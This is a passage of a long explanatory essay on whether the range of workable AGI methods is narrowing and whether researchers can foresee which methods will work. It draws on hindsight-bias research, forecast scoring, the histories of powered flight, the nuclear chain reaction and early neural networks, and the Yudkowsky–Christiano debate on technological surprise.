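# Is the range of workable AGI designs narrowing, and can researchers tell in advance which methods will work?

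## What the question asks and how a prediction about methods can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Definitions vary, so two people who argue over whether AGI is close may disagree only about what the term means. Researchers disagree about which methods could produce AGI. Some think only methods close to today's will work, while others expect that many different methods could, including some that nobody has tried. They also disagree about whether anyone can tell which methods will work before testing them in a large, expensive attempt.

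Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units and the links between them, loosely modeled on the brain. Each link has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers determine how the network responds to an input, such as which word it produces after the start of a sentence. Training sets these numbers, so nobody writes them by hand. A computer runs the network on many examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. The standard way to calculate these adjustments is backpropagation. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers of units between input and output.

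Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple network with a million links does about one multiplication and one addition per link for each input, or roughly two million FLOP. Training repeats this across all the training examples, with more FLOP per pass. Architecture is the structure of the network, meaning its parts and how information passes between them. Two networks can have the same number of links and learn from the same examples but differ in architecture. Most large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, use an architecture called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

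### Three things "narrowing" can mean

The design space of a capability is the set of methods someone could use to build it. A person who says the design space of AGI is narrowing may mean that researchers are trying fewer methods, that they know of fewer methods that work, or that fewer methods could work. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

Counting papers gives some idea of what researchers are trying. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) identified the AI papers among 1.84 million papers posted to a public archive up to August 2020. They used a program to group the AI papers into topics by which words occur together in the abstracts, and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how far apart the topics were. On the measures that account for evenness, diversity rose strongly after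 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. Papers with company involvement covered a narrower range than the rest on every measure.

However, the range of topics levelled off rather than declined, and it doesn't measure the range of methods. A paper on medical scans and a paper on translation count as two topics even if both use deep learning, so the range of topics can grow while the range of methods shrinks. The same data hint at this, since topics from image recognition and language gained ground while topics from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down rules and logic for the machine, lost it. The papers also stop in 2020, so none of this covers more recent work.

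Even if researchers have converged on one family of methods, that wouldn't show that the others would fail. Early carmakers built steam, electric and combustion cars. Until recently almost every car on the road had a combustion engine, but electric cars were possible the whole time. Klinger and colleagues collect economists' explanations for this sort of outcome. A design that gets ahead attracts investment, trained people and matching equipment, which put it further ahead, even if the early lead was luck. And a researcher who keeps a rival design alive bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit. The light-water nuclear reactor, for example, became dominant because the military wanted it early on, although it suited civilian use less well than other designs.

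The methods known to work at a given time can mislead in the same way. James Somers wrote in a 2017 article, quoted by Klinger and colleagues, that backpropagation was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything". Many of the key ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and the 1980s, but the hardware, software and data to use them at scale came only in the 2010s. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, were an important part of that hardware. A list made in 1995 of methods known to work at scale would have left out deep learning, even though it could have worked all along with faster machines.

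What is possible doesn't change from one year to the next, so the claim that fewer methods could work is best read as being about harder goals. Many methods can recognise a handwritten digit, fewer can keep up a conversation, and perhaps only a handful, or one, can do most of what a skilled person does. Whether the number of workable methods does fall as goals get harder is an open question. Counting papers or listing past successes won't answer it, though a long run of failures by well-funded rival methods would be some evidence.

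### Predicting the goal, the date or the method

Someone making a prediction about AGI may be predicting whether it is reachable, when it will arrive, or which method will produce it. If these are skills, they are separate ones. Someone who said in 1895 that motor vehicles would replace the horse was right, and would have been right even if those vehicles had run on steam. Adding "within thirty years" made the prediction riskier but still didn't specify an engine. Only someone who also added "with combustion engines" showed method foresight, which is foresight about which method will work. An enthusiast for backpropagation in the 1980s could have been right about the method but wrong about the date by decades.

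Predicting which methods will work matters to anyone who wants to control who builds AGI. A government can't forbid an outcome directly, so it has to act on something that leads there, such as the supply of advanced chips or certain lines of research. That choice depends on assumptions about how AGI will be built. A rule will cover unknown methods only if they depend on the same thing it restricts. If every workable method needs enormous amounts of compute, a limit on chips covers all of them, including those nobody has thought of. If some neglected method would work on ordinary hardware, the limit misses it, and regulators won't know what to add until somebody has shown that the method works. So even if researchers are all trying the same thing, regulators still need to know what else could work.

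### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes it hard to test whether researchers can foresee which methods will work by looking at past breakthroughs and asking whether anyone saw them coming. People who know how something turned out tend to judge it more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on this bias.

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the opening of a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways in which it might have ended. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which reported one of the endings as what had happened. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated, in the light of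 the passage, how probable each ending had been. In one run, with 20 students to a group, the averages came out like this:

| Ending | Estimate by students who had read no ending | Estimate by students who had read that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
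| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events, two from history and two from psychotherapy, and ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the result. In a second run of the Gurkha passage, students who had read of a British victory gave the fact that British officers had learned caution after "sharp reverses" 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read no ending gave it 4.28. This second effect seems to me the bigger problem for the history of technology, because a reader who knows which method won will give the early signs in its favour more weight than they seemed to deserve at the time.

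People also found it hard to set aside what they knew about the ending. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked 94 others to guess what students without that knowledge had said, the gap was 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Asked to recall those estimates between two weeks and six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to the events that hadn't.

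Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the "answer as if you had not known" experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no difference between the groups, though an exploratory pooling of all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has such a similar title and result that it may well report the same data. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for the bias itself also includes much other work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that researchers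 have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

Patent law is the closest parallel to the question of methods. A US patent requires an invention that would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field at the time of the application (Mandel, *A Nonobvious Comparison*, 2016). Whoever decides this has already seen the finished invention. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel found that hindsight distorted these decisions more than it did other legal judgments, and that jury instructions explicitly warning against it didn't help. His later data provide only tentative evidence that technical training helps slightly.

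If warnings don't work, we have to be more careful about what we accept as evidence. A claim of foresight needs a statement dated before the outcome, because people's recollections drift towards what happened. The statement also has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Somers's article reports the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum's hope that his own line of work might one day take off as backpropagation did, though "it might take another couple decades". That hope is reasonable, but no result in the next ten years could contradict it. Misses also have to be counted along with hits. Someone who makes twenty independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right, and people will remember the one that was right. Similarly, if a hundred researchers each back a different method and one method wins, the researcher who backed it will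 seem to have had foresight.

### Scoring a forecast

With dated forecasts in hand, the next problem is how to grade them. The usual measure comes from meteorology, where, as Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the checking of forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets it out, is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

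$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_t$ is the probability the forecaster gave event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. A forecaster who gives that probability to an event that then happens scores $(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$. A rival who said 50% gets a lower score, $(0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.25$, and looks like a much better judge.

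But now give the two of them ten events of the same kind, of which one happens. The first forecaster says 10% each time, scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, and averages 0.09. The rival still has 0.25. In general, if an event has a true chance $p$ and a forecaster says $f$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is the same for every forecaster, and the first is smallest when $f$ equals $p$. Over many events, forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe, provided their beliefs are sound, but the score for a single event can depend mostly on luck.

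A single outcome cannot show that a 10% forecast was badly judged, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The outcome is still some evidence, since it was five times as likely if the rival's 50% was right as if the 10% was right. A reader with no other reason to prefer either forecaster should lean towards the rival, but good reasons for the lower figure could easily outweigh this modest shift. Fischhoff makes a similar point about the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s. No such war happened, so an estimate of 100% was wrong, but nobody can disprove any lower estimate, whether 7% or 98.6%.

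Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but breakthroughs in method are rare and each is unlike the one before, so almost nobody has a long enough record of predicting them for the average score to mean much. A rain forecast also has only two possible outcomes, while a forecast about methods needs a list of candidates, and the winner may not be on it. A careful forecaster will reserve some probability, say 20%, for "something nobody has proposed yet". If that comes true, she scores 0.64 on that item, which is better than the 1 scored by a colleague who reserved nothing. She gets the better score for allowing for a surprise, even though she knew no more than her colleague about what the new method would be.

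## Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay arguing that nobody will get a clear warning that AGI is close. He based much of his case on history, writing that key technologies often look decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people about to build them. His two main examples are Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off and then flew in 1903, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and in 1942 ran the first one. Both figures come from later recollections, so they need some checking before anyone relies on them.

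### The "no fire alarm" argument

The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported it. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students placed with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people in a group are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it acceptable to leave. He compares advances in AI to the smoke, because somebody can always argue that the latest one means little, so no advance will make it acceptable for everyone to act.

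The history is meant to explain why people can still dispute the signs that a technology is close. To someone who doesn't know how to build a thing, it feels equally difficult whether it is fifty years away or two. The date also depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less. Experts also judge difficulty by this year's tools, which can improve quickly. After asking on Twitter, Yudkowsky guessed that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

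He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was about Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60%, and the panelist doubted that any technique would reach 80 or 90% in time. Within months a paper reported about 70%. The forecast seems to have held, but not by a large margin. Programs reached 90% only in 2019.

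The essay's argument is about timing, so someone could accept it and still believe either that researchers already know which method will produce AGI or that they have no idea. The histories of powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction contain more evidence about methods than the essay's argument relies on.

### Wilbur Wright in 1901

In the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers tested a glider with a 22-foot wingspan on the North Carolina coast. It produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. On the way home, Wilbur made a gloomy remark to Orville that survives in three versions.

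Wilbur Wright gave the fifty-year version of his prediction in a speech to the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he says he predicted that men would fly some day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". The thousand-year version appears in Fred Kelly's *The Wright Brothers*, a 1943 biography that Orville read and corrected in manuscript. Yudkowsky used the fifty-year version in 2017, but *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for his later book with Nate Soares, uses the thousand-year version.

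The 1908 speech, given seven years after the remark, is the earliest of these accounts with a firm date. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "not within our lifetime" and "fifty years" mean roughly the same thing, and his own account is the more reliable one. Mississippi State University compares the thousand years to the fish that grows with each telling. People usually remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, but this one became less accurate over time, probably because a worse prediction makes a better anecdote.

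Even in its milder form, the remark reflects a bad month more than a considered view. In his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, on 13 May 1900, Wilbur had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). Four weeks after leaving the coast in 1901, he lectured to engineers in Chicago about errors in the published tables of air pressure. By Christmas the brothers had tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built from a wooden box. According to Kelly, Orville said long afterwards that the bad tables had been encouraging in a way, because they meant that flight needed more knowledge, not that it was impossible.

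Wilbur foresaw that flight was possible but badly misjudged the date. He did rather well on the method. He argued in the same letter of 1900 that a man can fly without a motor but not without knowledge and skill, a specific claim that could have turned out wrong. The brothers worked in that order: they learned to balance and steer a glider, measured their wings, and added an engine last.

Most informed people in 1902 would probably have expected someone other than the Wrights to succeed first. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unmanned steam-powered models for more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. He concentrated on a powerful engine and a craft that would be stable by itself, but it fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. The Wrights flew nine days after the second failure,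 covering 852 feet on their best attempt, according to American Heritage. Alexander Graham Bell also wanted automatic stability and sought it in kites made of tetrahedral cells, according to Smithsonian Magazine, while Alberto Santos-Dumont had been steering gas-filled airships over Paris since 1898. Each of these men put time or money into his own method, so one of them was likely to look prescient afterwards. Wilbur's letter gives a reason for his choice, which makes his success better evidence of foresight than a lucky guess would be, but it is still only one success among several attempts.

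The Wrights' design was also only one of several that could work. Within about a decade, most builders had moved the front elevator to the tail and replaced the twisting wings with hinged flaps. Later aircraft still needed control about every axis, but builders had found other ways to provide it.

Newspapers were much more dismissive than the inventors. At Christmas 1897, the Washington Post declared, "It is a fact that man can't fly" (quoted in the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*). *If Anyone Builds It* gives more weight to a New York Times article that put flight one to ten million years away, 69 days before the Wrights flew. But the passage is a joke that works out how long evolution would take to fit a wingless bird for flight, then applies the figure to mathematicians and mechanics. It shows that ridiculing flight was respectable in 1903, but it is weak evidence of what a well-informed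 person could have known.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Atomic power had a far better-informed sceptic. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing particles at them. A hit could release more energy than the particle carried, but almost every particle missed, so the process as a whole wasted energy. Rutherford was right about that method. His mistake was to extend the argument to every other method, including those nobody had thought of. (Yudkowsky's essay has him dismissing energy from fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938.)

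The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read a report of the speech. By his own later account, it annoyed him, and he soon thought of a way around the problem it described. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could trigger two more reactions, and the process would continue without further bombardment.

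Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on $k$, the average number of neutrons from one reaction that go on to cause another. A single neutron has, on average, $k^n$ descendants after $n$ generations. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with $k = 0.999$ has practically died out, since $0.999^{10{,}000}$ is about 0.00005, while with $k = 1.001$ one neutron has become about 22,000. A device just below $k = 1$ is therefore useless as a source of power, although it may contain nearly everything the working device does.

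Szilard's patent applications from 1934 document his idea of a nuclear chain reaction, though the story that it came to him on a London street rests on his memory. He had foreseen that a chain reaction was possible and had the right principle, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. He tried to interest people in beryllium, then spent time on indium, and neither worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, to say that there was no longer any point in keeping it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. This is a stronger example for Yudkowsky than either of his own, because a letter from the time shows that the person with the most foresight in the field had nearly given up just as the discovery he needed was made.

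Fermi's 10% estimate also comes from Szilard, in reminiscences he recorded around 1960. Early in 1939, after news of fission reached New York, Szilard wanted physicists to keep any work on a chain reaction secret. He and Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's at Columbia University, went to see Fermi, who said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so perhaps allow a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

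The 10% figure is one physicist's memory, some twenty years later, of another's offhand remark. If it is accurate, Fermi made the estimate before anyone had measured whether fission releases spare neutrons. By the spring, Fermi's group, Szilard with Walter Zinn, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had all found that it does. Fermi didn't make much of an error by estimating 10% and then going to the laboratory to find out, and a single outcome couldn't show that he had. Calling him 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible is arithmetically equivalent, but it makes a guess sound like a conviction. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi said atomic power was fifty years away. Yudkowsky says he has lost the source for this, so the claim is best left out until someone finds it.

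After 1939 the insiders could measure their own progress. Fermi's team built a series of test piles of uranium and graphite, too small to sustain a chain reaction, and used them to estimate $k$ for a very large pile of the same materials. The first gave 0.87 in 1941. Purer materials and better layouts raised the estimate above 1 during 1942, and in December the full-sized pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Fermi saw this coming once he was inside the leading project. Secrecy kept the estimates from nearly everyone else, but a forecaster with access to them in mid-1942 could have predicted the method and the approximate date.

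Early nuclear reactors also had rival designs. Neutrons from fission are too fast to split ordinary uranium efficiently, so a reactor fuelled with it needs a light material to slow them down. The Americans used graphite, while the French and German groups preferred heavy water, a scarce form of water with a heavier kind of hydrogen. The Germans had tested graphite in 1941 and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, most likely because their samples were impure. They never achieved a chain reaction, but an American reactor began running on heavy water in 1944. The German project failed because it lacked materials and priority, so its failure was not evidence that heavy water couldn't work.

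Nobody knew in advance when an atomic bomb would be ready. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the letter Szilard helped write to warn the US government in 1939 couldn't have said it would take six years. The letter was also wrong about the weapon's form, suggesting that a bomb might travel into a port by ship and could well be too heavy for an aircraft.

### Was flight a neglected field?

Yudkowsky chose his examples because they surprised people. Accurate forecasts, such as an inventor saying five years and taking five, rarely become stories, and the essay doesn't count them. Yudkowsky concedes that some people said "fifty years" and were right. His examples show that a technology can arrive soon after a leading expert calls it distant, but two or three episodes can't show how often that happens.

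Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a more specific objection in a published 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that this was closely tied to how few people were working on it. In a follow-up with Ngo and colleagues, he reduced his view to two claims, that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable and that more people do the work when the returns are larger. Together these claims imply that surprises are common where little is at stake but rare in a big industry, where many teams have already looked for easy gains. He thinks modern AI is such an industry and that early aviation is therefore a poor guide to it.

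The evidence supports Christiano better on money than on people. Hale (2008) says that a huge number of people were working on heavier-than-air flight in the early twentieth century, and Smithsonian Magazine describes rivals far better funded than the Wrights. But even a large grant, such as Langley's $50,000, was tiny compared with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb and cost about $2 billion. A 1908 press report in Progress praised the Wrights for working without money, influence or research funds. Christiano treats the bomb as an extreme case that still partly fits his view, since it took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money, in a country that accounted for roughly 35% of world munitions spending.

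In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that important prototypes often appear outside the main work of a big field. He compares the Wright Flyer with all spending on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile with all military research. Both fields had a great deal of money, but little of it went to the design that worked. He says advances often come "where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Even if a trillion dollars were spent on AI, a small group working on something odd could likewise find the decisive method.

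Whether the Wrights worked in a neglected field depends on how broadly one defines the field. In 1900, powered aeroplanes were a small field, flight including balloons and airships was a larger one, and transport was enormous. Given the same facts, Christiano can call the Wrights' field neglected and Yudkowsky can call it part of a crowded one. Neither gives a rule for setting the boundary in advance, so a supporter of either view can redraw it after the next breakthrough to fit that view.

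Events after 1903 give some evidence of how hard the Wrights' method was to find once people had reason to look. By October 1905 the brothers had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage, and then they stopped flying until 1908. Experimenters in France had heard of their results and wanted to match them. Three of the best known predicted that they would surpass the Wrights within three months. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, Wilbur noted that two years had passed since that prediction and held to his forecast that an independent solution would take at least five. A historian whose work American Heritage draws on says that French aviation floundered for six years until Wilbur's demonstrations in the summer of 1908. The French did fly before then, but without the Wrights' control in turns.

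We can't fully test Wilbur's forecast, because after his demonstrations in 1908 nobody in Europe was working independently of him. Still, several well-funded people cared a great deal about flight, had been told it was possible, and kept building machines they could barely steer. Their delay counts against the idea that the field was merely unprofitable and anyone who cared could have done the same.

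The 2021 exchanges ended with a disagreement about how much weight to give history. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested starting from a base rate. If one technology in twenty had a sudden, huge impact, he would start at 5% for a new one and adjust for anything unusual about it, such as "entirely new physics". Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the general rate nearly irrelevant once you know what kind of thing you are building, just as it doesn't matter that most shops don't sell books when you are standing in a bookshop. Both proposals assume that people can tell what kind of technology they are dealing with, which Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, could not do in 1933.

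### What larger sets of forecasts show

A few researchers have scored every forecast in a long list of technology forecasts, which avoids choosing only memorable cases. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examines 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, writing in 1967, considered very likely in the last third of the century. The list ranged from pocket telephones to artificial moons for lighting large areas at night. Judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and on time. In computing and communications, though, about 80% came true, while no other field reached 50%. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the underlying components, which forecasters could extrapolate.

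Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found them fairly accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were again more accurate than those about physical effects. Carie Mullins (2012), of the Tauri Group consultancy, studied a larger and more mixed collection. In the journal version, written with Shannon Fye and others, short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and numerical methods predicted timing better than experts did. However, experts had the largest share of forecasts that eventually came true. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

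That last result matters for Yudkowsky's argument because, if technologies typically looked further away than they were, forecasters would on average have predicted dates that were too late, and these forecasters did not. Many of Kahn and Wiener's failed predictions were of things they expected by 2000 that we still don't have. Yudkowsky could reply that the lists contain only things people thought worth predicting, and so leave out the inventions nobody imagined. He could also say that errors in both directions would be expected if forecasters can't tell at all when a technology will arrive, which is the central claim of his essay. The Wright and Fermi stories only illustrate errors in one direction, where the technology arrived sooner than expected.

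The essayist Gwern Branwen draws a similar distinction in *Timing Technology*. He argues that forecasters and inventors often describe a future product quite accurately, but that this knowledge is nearly useless to investors because success depends on when the supporting technologies become cheap enough. Many companies that failed in the dot-com crash around 2000 had ideas, such as home delivery of groceries, that later companies turned into large businesses. His examples support the view that people foresee possibilities better than dates, but he chose them to make that point, so they aren't a representative sample.

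Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can vary widely. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers published in 2017, those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked a nearly equivalent question, about automating all occupations, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The second group had first estimated dates for a series of individual occupations, which may explain part of the gap. According to If Anyone Builds It, the estimate for the first general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2033 in 2023. It has changed much less since then, and Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026.

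None of these studies separately scored whether forecasters predicted the method. Kahn and Wiener were credited with predicting pocket telephones, though they didn't say how the network would work. Computing forecasts also did well partly because one trend continued. Their record gives some reason to trust forecasts that extend a method already in use, but hardly any to trust a claim that no other method will appear.

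### Simultaneous discovery

If several people make the same discovery independently, it was presumably within reach of anyone with the right background. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They concluded that inventions depend heavily on existing knowledge and much less on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) examined 264 cases and went further, arguing that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern and that many discoveries credited to one person look unique only because others dropped their work when they heard the result.

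Lists like these contain only the discoveries that more than one person made, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that chance might account for Merton's figures. Imagine 1,000 ripe apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The share of apples that exactly $n$ people reach for is close to

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-1}}{n!}$$

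and the numbers compare with Merton's like this:

| Independent finders | Expected by chance, per 1,000 discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits well except in the last row, where Merton found more cases than expected by chance. If the model is roughly right, many simultaneous discoveries can occur even while a larger number are missed. Of every 1,000 discoveries within reach, 264 would have two or more finders and 368 would have none. Nobody can count the missed discoveries, so their number is inferred from the shape of the curve. The model also assumes that all discoveries are equally easy to make, but the last row suggests that some are much easier than others.

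The lists also use a loose standard for what counts as the same discovery, so one entry can cover different methods. Ogburn and Thomas include the electric telegraph, which Samuel Morse in America and William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone in England both had by 1837. Morse's machine made marks on a strip of paper, while the English one moved needles to point at letters. They count as one invention only if we go by purpose rather than design. The case suggests that the goal was within reach of many people and that more than one method led to it.

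Three teams measured the spare neutrons within a few months of Hahn and Strassmann's publication, because every nuclear physicist could see that this was the next experiment and many had the equipment for it. The Wrights, by contrast, shared most of their wing measurements only with a few friends, and no one matched them for years. Scientific American's *Why Did the Wright Brothers Succeed When Others Failed?* recounts Chanute's 1890 prediction that "no one man" was likely to have all the skills the problem required, though two men turned out to be enough.

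## Neural networks from 1958 to 2012

For most of the period from 1958 to 2012, the majority of AI researchers expected little of neural networks. Both sides published their views at the time, so this history relies less on late recollections than the Wright and Fermi stories do. They also disagreed more about method than about whether machines would ever recognise pictures or speech.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

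In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research showed reporters in Washington the perceptron, an early neural network that Rosenblatt simulated on an IBM computer. It classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or the right of its field of view, and was correct 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a second article, in which Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that one further, difficult step would let them translate speech. Neural networks can now do both, but Rosenblatt gave no date, and neither he nor anyone else knew then how to train a network to do these things.

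Rosenblatt acknowledged the perceptron's limits in his technical writing. The perceptron treated two pictures as similar if they covered mostly the same points on its grid of sensors, so it couldn't tell triangles from squares when either could appear anywhere on the grid.

A more basic limit appears in a network with only two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives 1 as its output if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

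$$\text{output} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes "and". Exclusive-or (XOR) means "one or the other but not both". The third column below gives the condition that each case puts on the weights.

| Inputs | Correct output | What a single layer needs | Total at the output with one extra unit |
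|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | $0 \le \theta$ | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $w_1 > \theta$ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $w_2 > \theta$ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is zero or more, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2$ must exceed $\theta$. This contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

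The last column shows how an extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output fixes this. The unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total. With an output threshold of 0.5, the network now gets every case right.

A single unit cannot compute XOR, and the share of functions it can compute falls quickly as inputs are added. With two inputs, it can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions. With three it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536, which is under 3%. J. K. Hawkins made this point in a 1961 review, with XOR as his example. He added that networks with more layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had found a general rule for training the middle layers.

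### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who both favoured symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They analysed a network with a layer of fixed detectors, each of which receives input from only a small part of a picture. Training adjusts only the weights between the detectors and the output.

Their best-known theorems concern two tasks. One is parity, or telling whether the number of dark points is odd or even, and they proved that it requires at least one detector that sees the entire picture. The other is connectedness, or telling whether a figure is all in one piece. For detectors that each see a small patch, the proof is short. Take a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at its left end would join them, a change at its right end would also join them, but both changes together would leave two pieces again. Let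 $S$ be the total reaching the output for the original figure, and let the two changes add $a$ and $b$. To be right about the first three figures, the network needs

$$S \le \theta, \qquad S + a > \theta, \qquad S + b > \theta$$

The first two conditions make $a$ positive. No detector covers both ends, so the sum for the fourth figure is $S + a + b$. This exceeds $S + b$, which is already above the threshold, so the network wrongly classifies the figure as connected. The problem has the same structure as XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

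These theorems are still true, but Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing about networks with several trained layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. Their forecast about the method was wrong, but they labelled it as a guess. Readers who took the book as a proof that neural networks couldn't work misread it.

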